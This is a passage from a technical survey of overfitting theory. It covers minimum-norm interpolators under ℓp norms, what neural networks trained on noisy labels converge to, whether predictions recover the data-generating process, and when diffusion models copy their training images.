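The minimum-norm interpolator depends on which norm is minimised. Minimising the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, favours solutions that use few features. This helps when the true function depends on only a few of many equally strong features, the case in which the ℓ2 interpolator loses most of the signal. But the ℓ1 interpolator also concentrates the noise on a few features instead of spreading it thinly across many.

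According to Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, earlier work on Gaussian inputs found that the excess risk of the ℓ1 interpolator scales as

σ²/log(d/n)

This error goes to zero very slowly as the number of features per sample grows. Ignoring constants, it is 0.22σ² for a hundred features per sample and 0.07σ² for a million, while the ideal interpolator's error would be about 0.01σ² and 0.000001σ². Muthukumar and colleagues avoid this slow decline by combining two methods. One recovers the signal as a sparse method would, and the other fits the leftover noise by spreading it over all the features. The result still fits every label, and its error is of the same order as the lowest that any interpolator can reach.

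For Gaussian inputs, *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) gives sufficient conditions for benign overfitting under any norm. These conditions resemble those of Bartlett and colleagues, with effective ranks that depend on the chosen norm.

Barzilai and Shamir asked how much of this still holds when the inputs are not Gaussian. They also looked beyond the ℓ2 norm because Adam, a widely used training algorithm, tends in various settings towards the solution with the minimum ℓ∞ norm, the one whose largest coefficient is smallest. They considered the ℓp norms, which include ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and proved that for every p above 1, overfitting is benign if the features are independent and not heavy-tailed, a few of them carry the signal, and the rest are numerous and weak enough.

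How numerous and how weak the weak features must be depends on p. Their number N must be much larger than the number of samples n when p is at least 2. When p is smaller, N^(2/q) must be much larger than n, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For 10,000 samples and ignoring logarithmic factors, N must be far above 10,000 for p = 2, a million for p = 1.5 and 10²² for p = 1.1. The ℓ∞ interpolator needs much weaker features than the ℓ2 interpolator. With 10,000 samples and 10 million weak features, each feature's variance must be far below 10⁻¹⁰ for ℓ∞, compared with 10⁻³ for ℓ2. These conditions are sufficient, and Barzilai and Shamir do not claim that they are necessary.

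At p = 1 the result can fail altogether. In the counterexample, one strong feature takes the values +1 and −1, every weak feature takes the values +s and −s with s below 1, and the true function is zero. There are so many weak features that every possible pattern of signs across the training sample appears in at least one of them. The smallest ℓ1 norm of weak-feature coefficients that can fit the errors left by the strong feature is then the largest error divided by s, regardless of the other errors. So the strong feature's coefficient in the interpolator is the one that minimises the largest error, whereas ordinary regression would minimise the average squared error.

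This makes the coefficient very sensitive to outliers. Suppose that each label's noise, multiplied by the sign of the strong feature, is spread between −1 and 1, except for a single value of 5. The average of these values is close to zero in a large sample, but the coefficient that minimises the largest error is halfway between −1 and 5, which is 2. The excess risk from the strong feature alone is then 4. Barzilai and Shamir proved that, for a suitable noise distribution, the excess risk is at least σ² ln(n)/9 with probability at least 1/5, a bound that grows with the sample size.

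The counterexample needs more than 2n · 2ⁿ features, which is 42 million for 20 samples and about 10³² for 100. No real data set looks like this, and for 100 samples the lower bound is only about 0.5σ². But Gaussian inputs with the same covariances and number of features give benign overfitting, so a theorem that relies on Gaussian inputs may not hold for other inputs, even independent and bounded ones. A small simulation in the same paper gave a similar result with far fewer features. With 75 noisy samples and 2,000 features, all cosines of one variable, the ℓ1 interpolator predicted clearly worse than the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ ones.

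### When leaving the noise unfitted costs accuracy

In the cases so far, interpolation has at best done almost no harm to prediction. In other cases, a model has to fit most of the noise to predict as well as possible.

Hastie and colleagues found a case in which each feature is a noisy reading of a few hidden variables that determine the label. With many features per sample, the best ridge penalty is zero. The noise in the readings already shrinks the coefficients, as the weak features did in the earlier example, so a further penalty would shrink them too much.

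Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, proved a more general result for linear regression where the ratio of features to samples is fixed and greater than one. When the variance of the label noise, σ², is small, any method whose training error exceeds a constant times σ⁴ predicts worse than the best method, by an amount at least proportional to its training error. The true function has a training error of about σ². If σ² is 0.01, σ⁴ is 0.0001, so the best method has to fit nearly all of the noise.

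Ridge regression with equally strong features shows why. If the true coefficients are normally distributed, no method beats ridge regression with the best penalty. The table gives limiting excess risks for two features per sample and r² = 1, with training errors in brackets.

| Method | σ² = 0.01 | σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolator | 0.5100 (0) | 1.50 (0) |
| Ridge with the best penalty | 0.5096 (0.0002) | 0.78 (0.56) |
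| Ridge with a training error of σ² | 0.521 (0.01) | 0.82 (1) |

When the noise is weak, the best ridge penalty leaves only 2 percent of the noise variance unfitted, and interpolating is almost as accurate. Someone who knows the noise level and chooses a penalty that gives a training error of 0.01, the same as the true function's, does worse than the interpolator. A penalty that strong also shrinks the signal, which does more harm than keeping out the noise does good. When the noise is as strong as the signal, the interpolator does worse than a penalty chosen this way, and its excess risk is almost twice that of the best ridge penalty.

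None of the three methods converges in either column. With two features per sample, each loses at least half of the signal no matter how many samples there are. A model whose training error is well below the noise level may therefore be the best one available and still not be close to the true function.

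## What do neural networks trained on noisy labels converge to?

Kernel and linear methods have formulas for their predictions, so we can prove what they converge to. A neural network's predictions have no such formula because they result from a long training process. Most of the evidence about networks of realistic size is therefore experimental, and the theorems cover simplified networks or simplified ways of choosing a network.

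### Mislabelled cats

*Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) describes an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, which were relabelled as either animals or objects. The label of each training cat was then changed to "object" with probability 30 percent, which made about 3 percent of the 50,000 training labels wrong. Nakkiran and Bansal trained a Wide ResNet, an image-recognition network, on these labels until it fitted every one.

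The best possible classifier labels every cat as an animal, since 70 percent of cats have that label. The network instead classified roughly 30 percent of new cats as objects and made few extra errors on other animals, although no label had identified a cat. In another experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal mislabelled images from one of the ten classes with a probability that they varied from 0 to 1. The network's error rate on new images from that class rose almost in step with this probability. The best possible classifier's error rate would have stayed at zero and then jumped to one.

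The network's output thus resembles a random draw from the labels that occur at an input, not the most likely of them. If every label flips with probability p, such a network has an error of p on clean labels and 2p(1 − p) on new noisy labels, as the nearest-neighbour rule does in the limit of infinite data. Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that an interpolator reproduces the label frequencies within any group of inputs it could be trained to recognise. They proved this for the nearest-neighbour rule under mild conditions. A plain fully connected network, which cannot reliably tell cats from dogs, made errors that were not limited to cats.

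They also wrote that they did not expect such networks to approach the Bayes risk, even if the data and the network grew together, as long as the networks kept fitting every label, but they did not prove this. One exception in their results was a majority vote among many interpolating networks, which came much closer to the best classifier. The effect was similar whether the networks were trained on separate samples or on the same data from different random starting points. When the networks share the same data, their vote still fits every training label, because each network does, so interpolation alone does not force a network-based method to copy noise at the full rate.

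### Error that stops falling

In 2022, Mallinar and colleagues tested whether more data helps by training the same kind of Wide ResNet on larger and larger training sets. They used a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (four kinds of animal against four kinds of vehicle), flipped various fractions of the training labels, and measured the error on correctly labelled test images. More noise gave more error at every size, and the error levelled off above zero as the training set grew. The result was the same with all ten classes.

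On image data, part of a network's error comes from the difficulty of the task. Mallinar and colleagues removed that part with an artificial problem in which the right answer is always +1. The inputs were random points on a sphere in ten dimensions, and a fraction p of the training labels were −1. They trained networks with three layers of 1,024 units on 300 to 360,000 examples, until the mean squared training error was at most 0.0001. A model that always predicted the majority label would have had no clean error. The networks' clean error was almost proportional to p, even with the largest training sets.

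In the classification experiments, the error seemed to approach a line with slope one when plotted against the noise level. This matches the label-copying that Nakkiran and Bansal had seen, but nobody had derived it for trained networks. In regression, the slope can differ. For infinitely wide ReLU networks, Mallinar and colleagues' approximate formula gives an excess risk of order σ²/d, as it does for the Laplace kernel.

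To make wrong labels easy to fit, the experimenters trained these networks without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or similar techniques. They acknowledged that their models performed worse than the best models of the time. The data sets were of moderate size.

### Stopping before the noise goes in

The same networks did much better when training stopped early. Mallinar and colleagues trained them on photographs of the house-number digits 0 and 1 from the SVHN data set and used cross-validation to choose when to stop. The error on clean test images approached zero as the sample grew, even with many wrong labels. Stopping after one pass through the data gave the same pattern on handwritten digits sorted into odd and even. When training continued until the networks fitted every label, the error settled above zero on both data sets.

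One regression experiment tracked the error of a four-layer network throughout training, with a true function constant at 1 and a noise variance of 1. Training and test error first fell together, until the test error was close to the Bayes risk of 1. The training error then dropped below 1, which is possible only by fitting noise, and the test error began to rise. It levelled off at a value that hardly depended on the sample size. This agrees with the theorem of Haas and colleagues for kernels, in which a model can converge to the truth only if its training error approaches the noise variance. Mallinar and colleagues also cite a 2021 proof by Ji, Li and Telgarsky that certain wide, shallow networks are consistent when training stops early.

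More recent work has questioned whether early stopping helps the networks used in practice. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) hypothesizes that large, deep image classifiers with competitive test performance do not benefit from it, even with extensive label noise. Its experiments include checks on the optimizer, batch size, training set size and fraction of random labels. The paper notes that theoretical studies of shallow networks from 2025 reached the opposite conclusion.

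The 2022 experiments don't strictly contradict the hypothesis, because their networks were not competitive. Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not imply that interpolating networks are consistent. The hypothesis concerns how a network's error at the end of training compares with its error earlier in the same run, while consistency requires the final error to approach the Bayes risk as the data grow. Stopping early would not help a network whose error falls steadily from 50 to 15 percent, but if the Bayes risk is 10 percent, the network still has an excess risk of 5 percentage points.

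### Larger networks on the same data

Other recent experiments hold the data fixed and vary the network. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, with some wrong answers in the training data. As the networks grew, test error showed double descent across activation functions, noise levels and optimizers. With two of the activation functions, though, test accuracy clearly plateaued as the width increased towards 10,000. Networks too small to fit all the training data often gave the correct answer even for examples with a wrong label.

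A ceiling reached as the network grows does not show what happens as the sample grows, and in this task the sample cannot grow indefinitely and still be fitted exactly. If the numbers wrap around at 97, there are only 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs of numbers to add. A growing sample of independent draws would soon contain the same pair with conflicting answers, and no model can fit both.

*The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) compared identical networks trained with and without wrong labels on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When the networks had far more parameters than they needed to fit the data, noise barely changed the hidden representation, which is the list of numbers a network computes for each input before its final output. Each version of the representation could be predicted well from the other. The networks trained on noisy labels still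 made more test errors, which suggests that much of the harm arises in the step from the representation to the predicted class. If so, a network can organise its inputs sensibly and still attach wrong labels to some of them.

### One input feature

Haas and colleagues proved that infinitely wide ReLU networks behave like kernel methods and are inconsistent in fixed dimension. According to Mallinar and colleagues, overfitting would be catastrophic with some other activation functions.

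Networks of ordinary width are harder to analyze, and the most complete results are for a single input feature. Kornowski and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer, where the correct answer is again always +1 and each training label is flipped with probability p. Their results use a known fact about training with the usual classification losses. Once gradient descent with infinitely small steps has classified every training example correctly, the weights, ignoring their overall scale, converge to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions (the KKT conditions) for minimizing the size of the weights while giving each example an output that has the same sign as its label and a size of at least 1.

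For a large sample, every such point has a clean error between a constant times p⁵ and a constant times √p, so overfitting is tempered at any width. The lower bound holds because the network must be wrong somewhere inside each run of five neighbouring inputs that all have the wrong label, and such runs make up a fraction p⁵ of the sample. At p = 0.1, p⁵ is 0.00001 and √p is 0.32, so the bounds show that overfitting is tempered but only loosely constrain the size of the error. If the weights also reach a local minimum, the clean error is proportional to p. In that case, when one wrong label lies between two right ones, the network's output runs in a straight line from −1 at the wrong label to +1 at the next input, crossing zero halfway.

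For regression, *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) analyses the network with the smallest weights among all those that fit the data exactly. This network nearly joins the data points with straight segments, but it sometimes overshoots because one sharp bend needs slightly smaller weights than two milder ones with the same total change of slope. Suppose neighbouring inputs 0, 0.1, 1.1 and 1.2 have labels −1, 1, 1 and −1, and the points further out bend the curve the other way. Straight segments would stay at 1 across the middle gap. The network instead continues the steep line from the left until it meets the steep line from the right, at a height of 11.

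A spike is taller when the gaps on either side of it are shorter. Both gaps are shorter than a tenth of the typical gap about one time in 100, and the spike is then about 10 times the normal height. Both are shorter than a hundredth about one time in 10,000, and the spike is then about 100 times the normal height.

| Spike height | Frequency | Contribution to average absolute error | Contribution to average squared error |
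|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 |

Joshi and colleagues proved that overfitting is tempered for absolute error, where the rare tall spikes hardly matter. For squared error, each tenfold increase in spike height adds as much to the error as the last. Larger samples contain taller spikes, so by this rough calculation the error grows with sample size, though only logarithmically. They proved that the probability of the squared error exceeding any fixed value tends to one as the sample grows, which makes overfitting catastrophic.

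Even the absolute error is tempered only for typical samples. Its average over all possible samples is infinite, because the first two inputs are occasionally almost equal, and the line through them is then so steep that it reaches extreme values towards the edge of the range. Mallinar and colleagues defined their three categories by that average, so the same network would count as catastrophic under their definition. If the inputs are evenly spaced, a spike can at most double the height, and overfitting is tempered for all of these measures.

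The two papers agree once you account for what each measures. A classifier uses only the sign of the output, so a spike of height 11 reduces its accuracy no more than one of height 2.

### Many input features

The benign overfitting result of Kornowski and colleagues applies when the features vastly outnumber the samples, so that the training inputs are almost perpendicular to one another. Without a constant term, the network would need separate weights to raise its output at each correctly labelled example. It can fit the data with smaller weights by adding a positive constant everywhere and correcting it at the few wrong labels. A new input is also almost perpendicular to the training inputs, so the corrections barely affect the output there and the constant determines the prediction.

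The theorem's conditions are demanding. It requires roughly n² log n features, as mentioned earlier, and weights close to the smallest possible. In a version that assumes only the KKT conditions, which training is known to reach, the number of features must exceed n⁴ times the fourth power of the network's width, and the noise level must be below a constant divided by the width squared. For 1,000 samples and 50 units, that is about 6 × 10¹⁸ features and a flip probability of roughly 0.0004.

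The proof depends on biases, the constants that each unit adds to its input. Without them, a network with two units that fits even one wrong label misclassifies at least half of all new inputs. The proof also assumes that the true function is constant, and Kornowski and colleagues say it is unclear how to extend it to other functions.

Their experiments suggest that the conditions are stricter than necessary. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on 500 or 2,000 samples, for 20,000 passes through the data, and repeated each run ten times. As the number of features rose relative to the sample size, the clean error changed gradually from a straight line in p to nearly zero. One set of runs with 500 samples used up to 10,000 features, far fewer than the 250,000 that an n² condition would require. When p was close to one half, the clean error stayed well above zero even with the most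 features they tried. Changing the width from 50 to 3,000 or adding a layer made almost no difference.

### The smallest network and a random one

*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) replaces training with two rules that are easier to analyse. One picks the network with the fewest weights that fits the data, and the other picks at random from all the parameter settings that fit it. The networks are deep, with connection weights of 0 or 1, and the labels come from a small "teacher" network and are then flipped with probability p. If the flips are independent, the error on new noisy labels tends to 2p(1 − p) under both rules as the data grow. The error on clean labels therefore tends to p, as it does for the nearest-neighbour rule.

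The reason is a matter of counting bits. Suppose a model's clean error on new inputs is c. By luck alone, it would match a flipped training label with probability c and a correct one with probability 1 − c. Matching all of them for certain takes information from the data, at least

p log₂(1/c) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − c))

bits per example. For p = 0.1 this gives:

| Clean error c | Bits needed per example |
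|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.20 | 0.52 |

A network always needs the fewest bits to record the flips when its clean error c equals the flip rate p. Harel and colleagues proved that a network can record them with close to this minimum number of binary weights, so the smallest interpolating network has almost no extra bits and its clean error must be about p. A model with a lower clean error must confine each exception to a smaller region, which takes more bits to locate. If the flips depend on the input, the argument gives only an upper limit on the error. At p = 0.1, that limit is 0.28 on noisy labels, compared with an error of 0.18 when the flips are independent of the input.

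Randomly chosen networks behave the same way because a large network can contain the small one with its other units switched off, which leaves most of the remaining weights free to take any value. These settings are so numerous that a random choice usually picks one of them. This bias toward simple functions comes from the architecture alone.

The theorem requires the number of features to grow with the sample size n. If the inputs are lists of d binary features, all equally likely, n must stay far below 2^(d/2), since otherwise repeated inputs would have conflicting labels. With 100 features the cap is about 10¹⁵ samples, so d has to grow only like the logarithm of n. The networks need at least 16 layers and more than n^(3/4) units per layer, which is over 30,000 units for a million samples. At that size the error term for random networks is of order 0.7 even if you count only one such layer,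 so the convergence to 2p(1 − p) would be visible only with far more data.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, removed the restriction to binary weights. They draw the parameters of a ReLU network uniformly at random from all settings, within fixed limits, that fit every label to a small tolerance. They assume that a much smaller network can closely approximate the true function, and they let an adversary shift some of the labels by a bounded amount. Their proof adds a "memorization gadget" to the small network, a set of narrow bumps that reproduce the corrupted labels without changing the output at other inputs. Randomly drawn networks need not contain this gadget, but its existence guarantees that enough parameter settings both fit the data and predict well.

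When the adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the labels, the probability that a prediction is off by more than the tolerance is at most about Wε, where W is the width of the network, ignoring logarithms and other factors. Madhow and Wang call this a risk floor, but it only limits how small their upper bound can get, and the theorem does not prove that any error remains. With 1 percent of labels corrupted, the bound is about 0.5 for a width of 50 and about 1 for a width of 100, at which point it tells us nothing. The Wε estimate also holds only over a range of sample sizes, since the bound eventually grows like the logarithm of the sample size. If the corrupted fraction shrinks to zero as the data grow, the bound does too.

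Madhow and Wang call random sampling the "dumbest possible" learning rule. Nobody could run it on a network of useful size, but they chose it to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimizer.

### What gradient descent leaves open

The one-feature classification result of Kornowski and colleagues comes closest to a complete theorem about ordinary training, because it covers every point that gradient descent can converge to after fitting the labels. It assumes one hidden layer, a constant true function and infinitely small steps. Kornowski and colleagues list the question as open for a fixed number of features above one, and for a number of features that grows only in proportion to the sample size.

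Joshi and colleagues chose to study the network with the smallest weights because gradient descent is known to tend towards small weights in linear models and in classification. It is not well understood which networks gradient descent tends towards in regression with ReLU networks, so their theorem describes gradient descent only to the extent that training ends near the smallest-weight network.

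Interpolating networks cannot be proved inconsistent in fixed dimension without some condition on training, because the specially initialised networks of Park and colleagues fit every label and still converge to the truth. According to a 2024 summary by Harel and colleagues, all the results showing benign overfitting from more usual initialisations required more features than samples. The experiments suggest tempered overfitting for standard networks on data with a moderate number of features, but no theorem yet rules out better or worse behaviour for deep networks on realistic data.

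### Reading a limit from finite samples

No experiment reaches the limit of infinite data, but some use enough data to rule out particular possibilities. In the constant-function experiment, the sample grew from 300 to 360,000. An excess risk that shrank like 1/ln n, as it does for the inverse-distance rule, would have more than halved over that range, but the measured error settled onto a line. A slower decline is harder to rule out, because a risk proportional to 1/ln(ln n) would fall by only about a third. Slow growth is equally hard to detect. The squared error in the one-feature regression problem would only slightly more than double over the same range.

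The type of overfitting in these experiments also depends on the ratio of features to samples. Overfitting looks benign in a network trained on 500 samples with 10,000 features, but if the sample grew into the millions while the features stayed at 10,000, the ratio would move towards the region where the same experiments found tempered overfitting. Nobody knows the relevant number of features for photographs. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, but they vary together, so the effective dimension may be much lower.

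A network of fixed size can fit noisy labels exactly only up to some sample size, so an interpolating rule has to enlarge the network as the data grow. The CIFAR-10 experiments kept one architecture and stopped at the size of the data set. They measured where the error had settled by then for that network and training procedure, which may differ from the limit for a rule that enlarges the network.

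## If the predictions converge, has the process behind the data been recovered?

Predictions can converge without recovering the process behind the data. A consistent rule converges to the average label at each input, or to the most likely class, and many different processes share the same averages and classes. Even with unlimited data, accurate predictions may not reveal how the labels vary around the average, what happens at inputs that never occur in the sample, or what causes what.

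### The same function with different noise

Suppose the true function is again 2x and the noise has variance σ² = 1. The noise could follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), or a fair coin could set it to +1 or −1. The average label at each x is 2x in both cases, so a consistent interpolator approaches 2x in both.

At x = 2.5, the coin always gives a label of 4 or 6. Gaussian noise gives a label between 4 and 6 about 68 percent of the time and above 6.5 about 7 percent of the time. If labels above 6.5 are dangerous, the two processes call for different decisions, but the prediction is 5 for both.

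Statisticians usually estimate noise from the residuals, the differences between the training labels and the fitted values. In linear regression with n samples and d coefficients, the estimate of the noise variance σ² is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − d. For 10,000 patients with 500 measurements each, the divisor is 9,500. With as many coefficients as samples, the sum and the divisor are both zero. An interpolator's residuals are zero whatever the noise, so they carry no information about the noise.

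The sample does contain information about the noise distribution. When two training inputs are close together, the difference between their labels is almost exactly the difference between two noise terms, whose square averages 2σ². These differences cluster at −2, 0 and 2 for the coin-flip noise and form a bell curve for Gaussian noise. Held-out labels can also be used to estimate the distribution, because a consistent model's error at a new input is usually close to the noise in that input's label.

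An interpolating rule can even recover the whole distribution of labels if we change what it predicts. We choose a cutoff, say 6.5, replace each label by 1 if it is at most 6.5 and by 0 otherwise, and apply the inverse-distance rule with β = d. The average of the new labels at an input is the probability that the original label is at most 6.5, and by the 1998 theorem the rule's predictions converge to it on average. Repeating this for many cutoffs gives the distribution at each input. With a million samples, each estimate would be rough because it rests on only about 14 labels. But the two processes are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would distinguish them, although a model of the average label alone does not.

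### The right class with the wrong probabilities

In classification, the true function contains even less information about the noise. Suppose that a fair coin toss replaces each label with probability q in a two-class problem. Belkin points out that the best classifier stays the same. In experiments that he reproduces, models using the Laplace kernel fitted such labels exactly and still came close to the Bayes risk at q = 0.8, which makes 40 percent of the labels wrong in a two-class problem. We can't work out q from a classifier that returns the same classes at q = 0 and q = 0.8.

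Many classifiers also output a probability for each class, but fitting every label tends to make these probabilities inaccurate. Neural networks often convert a raw output z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and training minimises the log-loss, which is large when the network gives the observed label a low probability. Once a network fits every training label, multiplying all its raw outputs by a constant above 1 lowers the training loss further. The loss approaches zero only as the probability the network gives to every training label, right or wrong, approaches 1.

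The same multiplication changes the probabilities at new inputs but not the predicted classes. A raw output of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.62. Multiplying the output by 10 raises the probability to 0.993, and multiplying it by 20 raises it to 0.99995.

The next table shows the effect of this when labels flip with probability 0.1. Each model predicts the correct class at every new input, so all four have zero excess misclassification risk.

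| Probability given to the correct class | Error on new labels | Average log-loss, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (the true value) | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| 0.999 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.9999 | 0.10 | 1.33 |

A model that gives both classes a probability of one half has a log-loss of 1 bit. When the labels are noisy, a model that always picks the more likely class can have a log-loss just as high if it is 99.9 percent confident each time.

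Interpolation alone does not force this outcome. If the classes are coded as 0 and 1, the inverse-distance average approaches the true probability of class 1 at new inputs, although it equals 0 or 1 at every training input. The probability is lost only when the rule rounds the average to a class. Nikolaou proves that the outputs of a consistent classifier converge to the minimum information sufficient for the best decisions. His artificial task showed that this can be too little to recover the true probabilities.

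### Why a class is easier to find than an average

An estimated probability gives the right class as long as it falls on the correct side of one half. A rule that estimates the probabilities consistently therefore also classifies consistently, but the reverse does not hold.

Simplex interpolation, which averages the labels at the d + 1 corners around a new input, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each corner's label flips with probability 0.1 and the new input is equally likely to fall anywhere in the simplex. The rule picks the wrong class only where the flipped corners have more than half the total weight. This gives the following limits for unlimited data:

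| Number of features | Limiting excess risk in regression, at most | Limiting clean error in classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67σ² | 10% |
| 10 | 0.17σ² | 1.0% |
| 20 | 0.09σ² | 0.09% |
| 50 | 0.04σ² | less than 0.0001% |

With 50 features, the regression error is still about 4 percent of the noise variance, while the classifier is wrong on fewer than one input in a million. Neither error reaches zero for a fixed number of features, but classification needs far fewer features to make its error negligible.

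### Inputs that never occur, and causes

Excess risk weights each squared error by how often the input occurs. Suppose a model's predictions are off by 3 units for patients over 90, who make up 0.1 percent of a hospital's records. These patients add 0.001 × 9 = 0.009 to the excess risk. In a nursing home where half the patients are over 90, the same errors would add 4.5. A consistent rule would eventually correct these errors, because the hospital's records include some patients over 90. If they included none, the model could predict anything for such patients without affecting its excess risk, however large the sample.

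The direction of cause and effect can remain hidden even where data are plentiful. Consider two processes:

- x is Gaussian with variance 1, and y equals 0.5x plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.75.
- y is Gaussian with variance 1, and x equals 0.5y plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.75.

Both processes produce pairs with the same joint distribution, and in both the average of y at a given x is 0.5x. But if someone intervenes and sets x to 2, the average of y becomes 1 in the first process and stays at 0 in the second. No amount of data collected without intervening can distinguish the two, so the process is not identifiable here. A model with zero excess risk is equally compatible with both.

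### Fitting a whole distribution

A model that had recovered the process could also produce new examples, as generative models do. For a sample of n different examples, the best-fitting distribution, called the empirical distribution, gives each example a probability of 1/n and everything else zero. A generative model that matches this distribution can only return copies of its training data.

The empirical distribution approaches the true distribution in a weak sense. The sample frequency of any event chosen in advance, such as a height below 1.70 metres, approaches the event's true probability. The typical error is at most 0.5/√n for a sample of n people, or 0.005 for 10,000. Sample averages of bounded quantities also converge to their true means.

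In a stronger sense, the empirical distribution never gets any closer to the true one. It gives a probability of 1 to the event that an example is identical to one of the n in the sample. If the measurements are continuous, the true probability of this event is 0, however large n is. The guarantee for events chosen in advance does not apply, because this event depends on the sample.

### Why an exact fit means copying

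This concern arises in practice with diffusion models, which generate most of today's AI images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. Developers train one by adding noise to real images and adjusting a network to reconstruct the originals.

For a finite training set, the reconstruction with the lowest possible training loss is a weighted average of all the training images. An image at distance r from the noisy input has a weight of exp(−r²/2s²), where s is the noise level. *From Modes to Memories* (López Amado, Fumero and Locatello, 2026) uses this exact formula to study copying. Suppose the training set consists of the numbers 2 and 6, and the noisy input is 3. With s = 4 the reconstruction is 3.75, and with s = 0.5 it is 2.00. Generation lowers the noise level gradually, so with this formula it ends at a training example.

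When a model predicts labels, its training loss depends only on its predictions at the n training inputs, so interpolators can differ everywhere else. In diffusion training, the added noise spreads each image over a whole region, so every noisy input has only one best reconstruction. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, therefore argue that benign overfitting has no counterpart in diffusion models, because a diffusion model that has fully memorized its training set produces copies instead of new images.

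According to *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin et al., 2025), the exact minimiser of a diffusion model's training loss copies its training data unless the sample grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 dimensions, so no real data set is large enough. Trained networks still stop copying at modest sample sizes because they do not reach the exact minimum.

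### When diffusion models copy

López Amado and colleagues trained networks with 26 million parameters on subsets of CIFAR-10, all for 15,000 steps. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

With up to 500 training images, between 52 and 100 percent of the generated images were copies. With 2,000 training images, 4 of 50,000 generated images were copies, and with 10,000 or more there were none.

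Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, used the same test for copies and found a similar transition on several data sets. They fitted a critical training-set size. Nearly all the output is copied far below this size, half is copied at about a quarter of it, and copying stops just above it. The critical size was about 600 images for a network with 32 million parameters trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and about 1,330 for one with 20 million parameters trained on CIFAR-10. It grows slowly with the network, by a factor of about 2.2 on ImageNet when the number of parameters increases tenfold.

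These thresholds depend on the length of training. Bonnaire and colleagues, who also used this test, trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 photographs of faces. The networks produced good images after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of photographs n, and began to copy after about 300n steps. With 1,000 photographs, the model therefore produces good new images between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps. With 10,000, it does so until about 3 million steps, and with fewer than about 330, copying starts before the images are good. Marion and Wu instead dated the start of memorization by when the loss on held-out images began to diverge from the training loss. They also found that it was proportional to n, on CIFAR-10 with 2,048 to 16,384 images.

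A sample can also be too large for the network to copy. Buchanan and Pai (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, compared the training losses of a copying model and a generalizing model at the same limited network size. In experiments with synthetic and image-like data, they could predict when trained networks would switch to copying by finding the network size at which the copying model's loss fell below the generalizing model's.

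Repeated examples can make copying return even when the data set is large. López Amado and colleagues added duplicates of 64 images to the full CIFAR-10 training set, so that each appeared between 2 and 800 times. These images then made up 20 percent of the training examples but, by a different published test for copies, 33 percent of the output (16,605 of 50,000 generated images). In regression, repeated inputs help a model average out noise, but here the repetition made the model overproduce the repeated images.

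### New images from the wrong distribution

A model that no longer copies its training images has not necessarily learned the true distribution. The usual quality score for generated images, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the averages and covariances of their features with those of real images, and lower is better. Pai and colleagues found that FID improved with more training images even while the models only copied, because a larger set of copies covers more of the distribution, as the weak convergence of the empirical distribution implies. When the training set was just large enough for copying to stop, FID got worse, and the generated images were new but blurred. FID improved again as the training set grew further.

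Marion and Wu measured FID and a related distance against both the training images and held-out ones. Each measure gave nearly equal results on the two sets throughout training, even as the network went from producing new images to copying training images. Such scores therefore cannot distinguish a model that has learned the distribution from one that has stored a large enough sample of it.

Another test is to train two models on separate data and compare them. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) describes such pairs as converging to the same model at moderately large sample sizes. Agreement shows that the output depends little on the particular sample, but two models with the same architecture can share the same errors. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025), for example, models trained on moderate amounts of data generated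 by a hierarchy of grammar rules learned only the lowest levels before they started to memorize. Stopping early would therefore avoid copying but would not recover the whole grammar.

Pan and Kern (2026), in *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models*, tested how these differences affect a scientific use by training diffusion models on simulated maps of hydrogen in the universe. A model trained on 64 maps reproduced its training data almost exactly, but the maps it generated matched real simulations in their pixel values and power spectrum, which measures how strongly a map varies at each scale.

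They then used a version of the model to generate maps with a given density of matter, and estimated the density from 64 generated maps for each of 32 held-out simulated universes. The estimates were right on average but varied too little. The 68 percent intervals contained the true density in 9 of 32 cases and the 95 percent intervals in 16, compared with 27 and 32 for maps from the original simulations.

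With 1,024 training maps, the generated maps were no longer copies, but they lacked about a third of the large-scale variation, and the intervals held the true value in only 15 and 19 cases. With 4,096 and 32,768 maps, the 68 percent intervals held the true value in 25 and 24 cases, close to the result for the original simulations. The 95 percent intervals still held it in too few cases, even with 32,768 maps. Pan and Kern tested one set of simulations, one kind of map and one physical parameter, so other problems may need different sample sizes.

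## What does an upper bound on error show about new observations, and what does it leave open?

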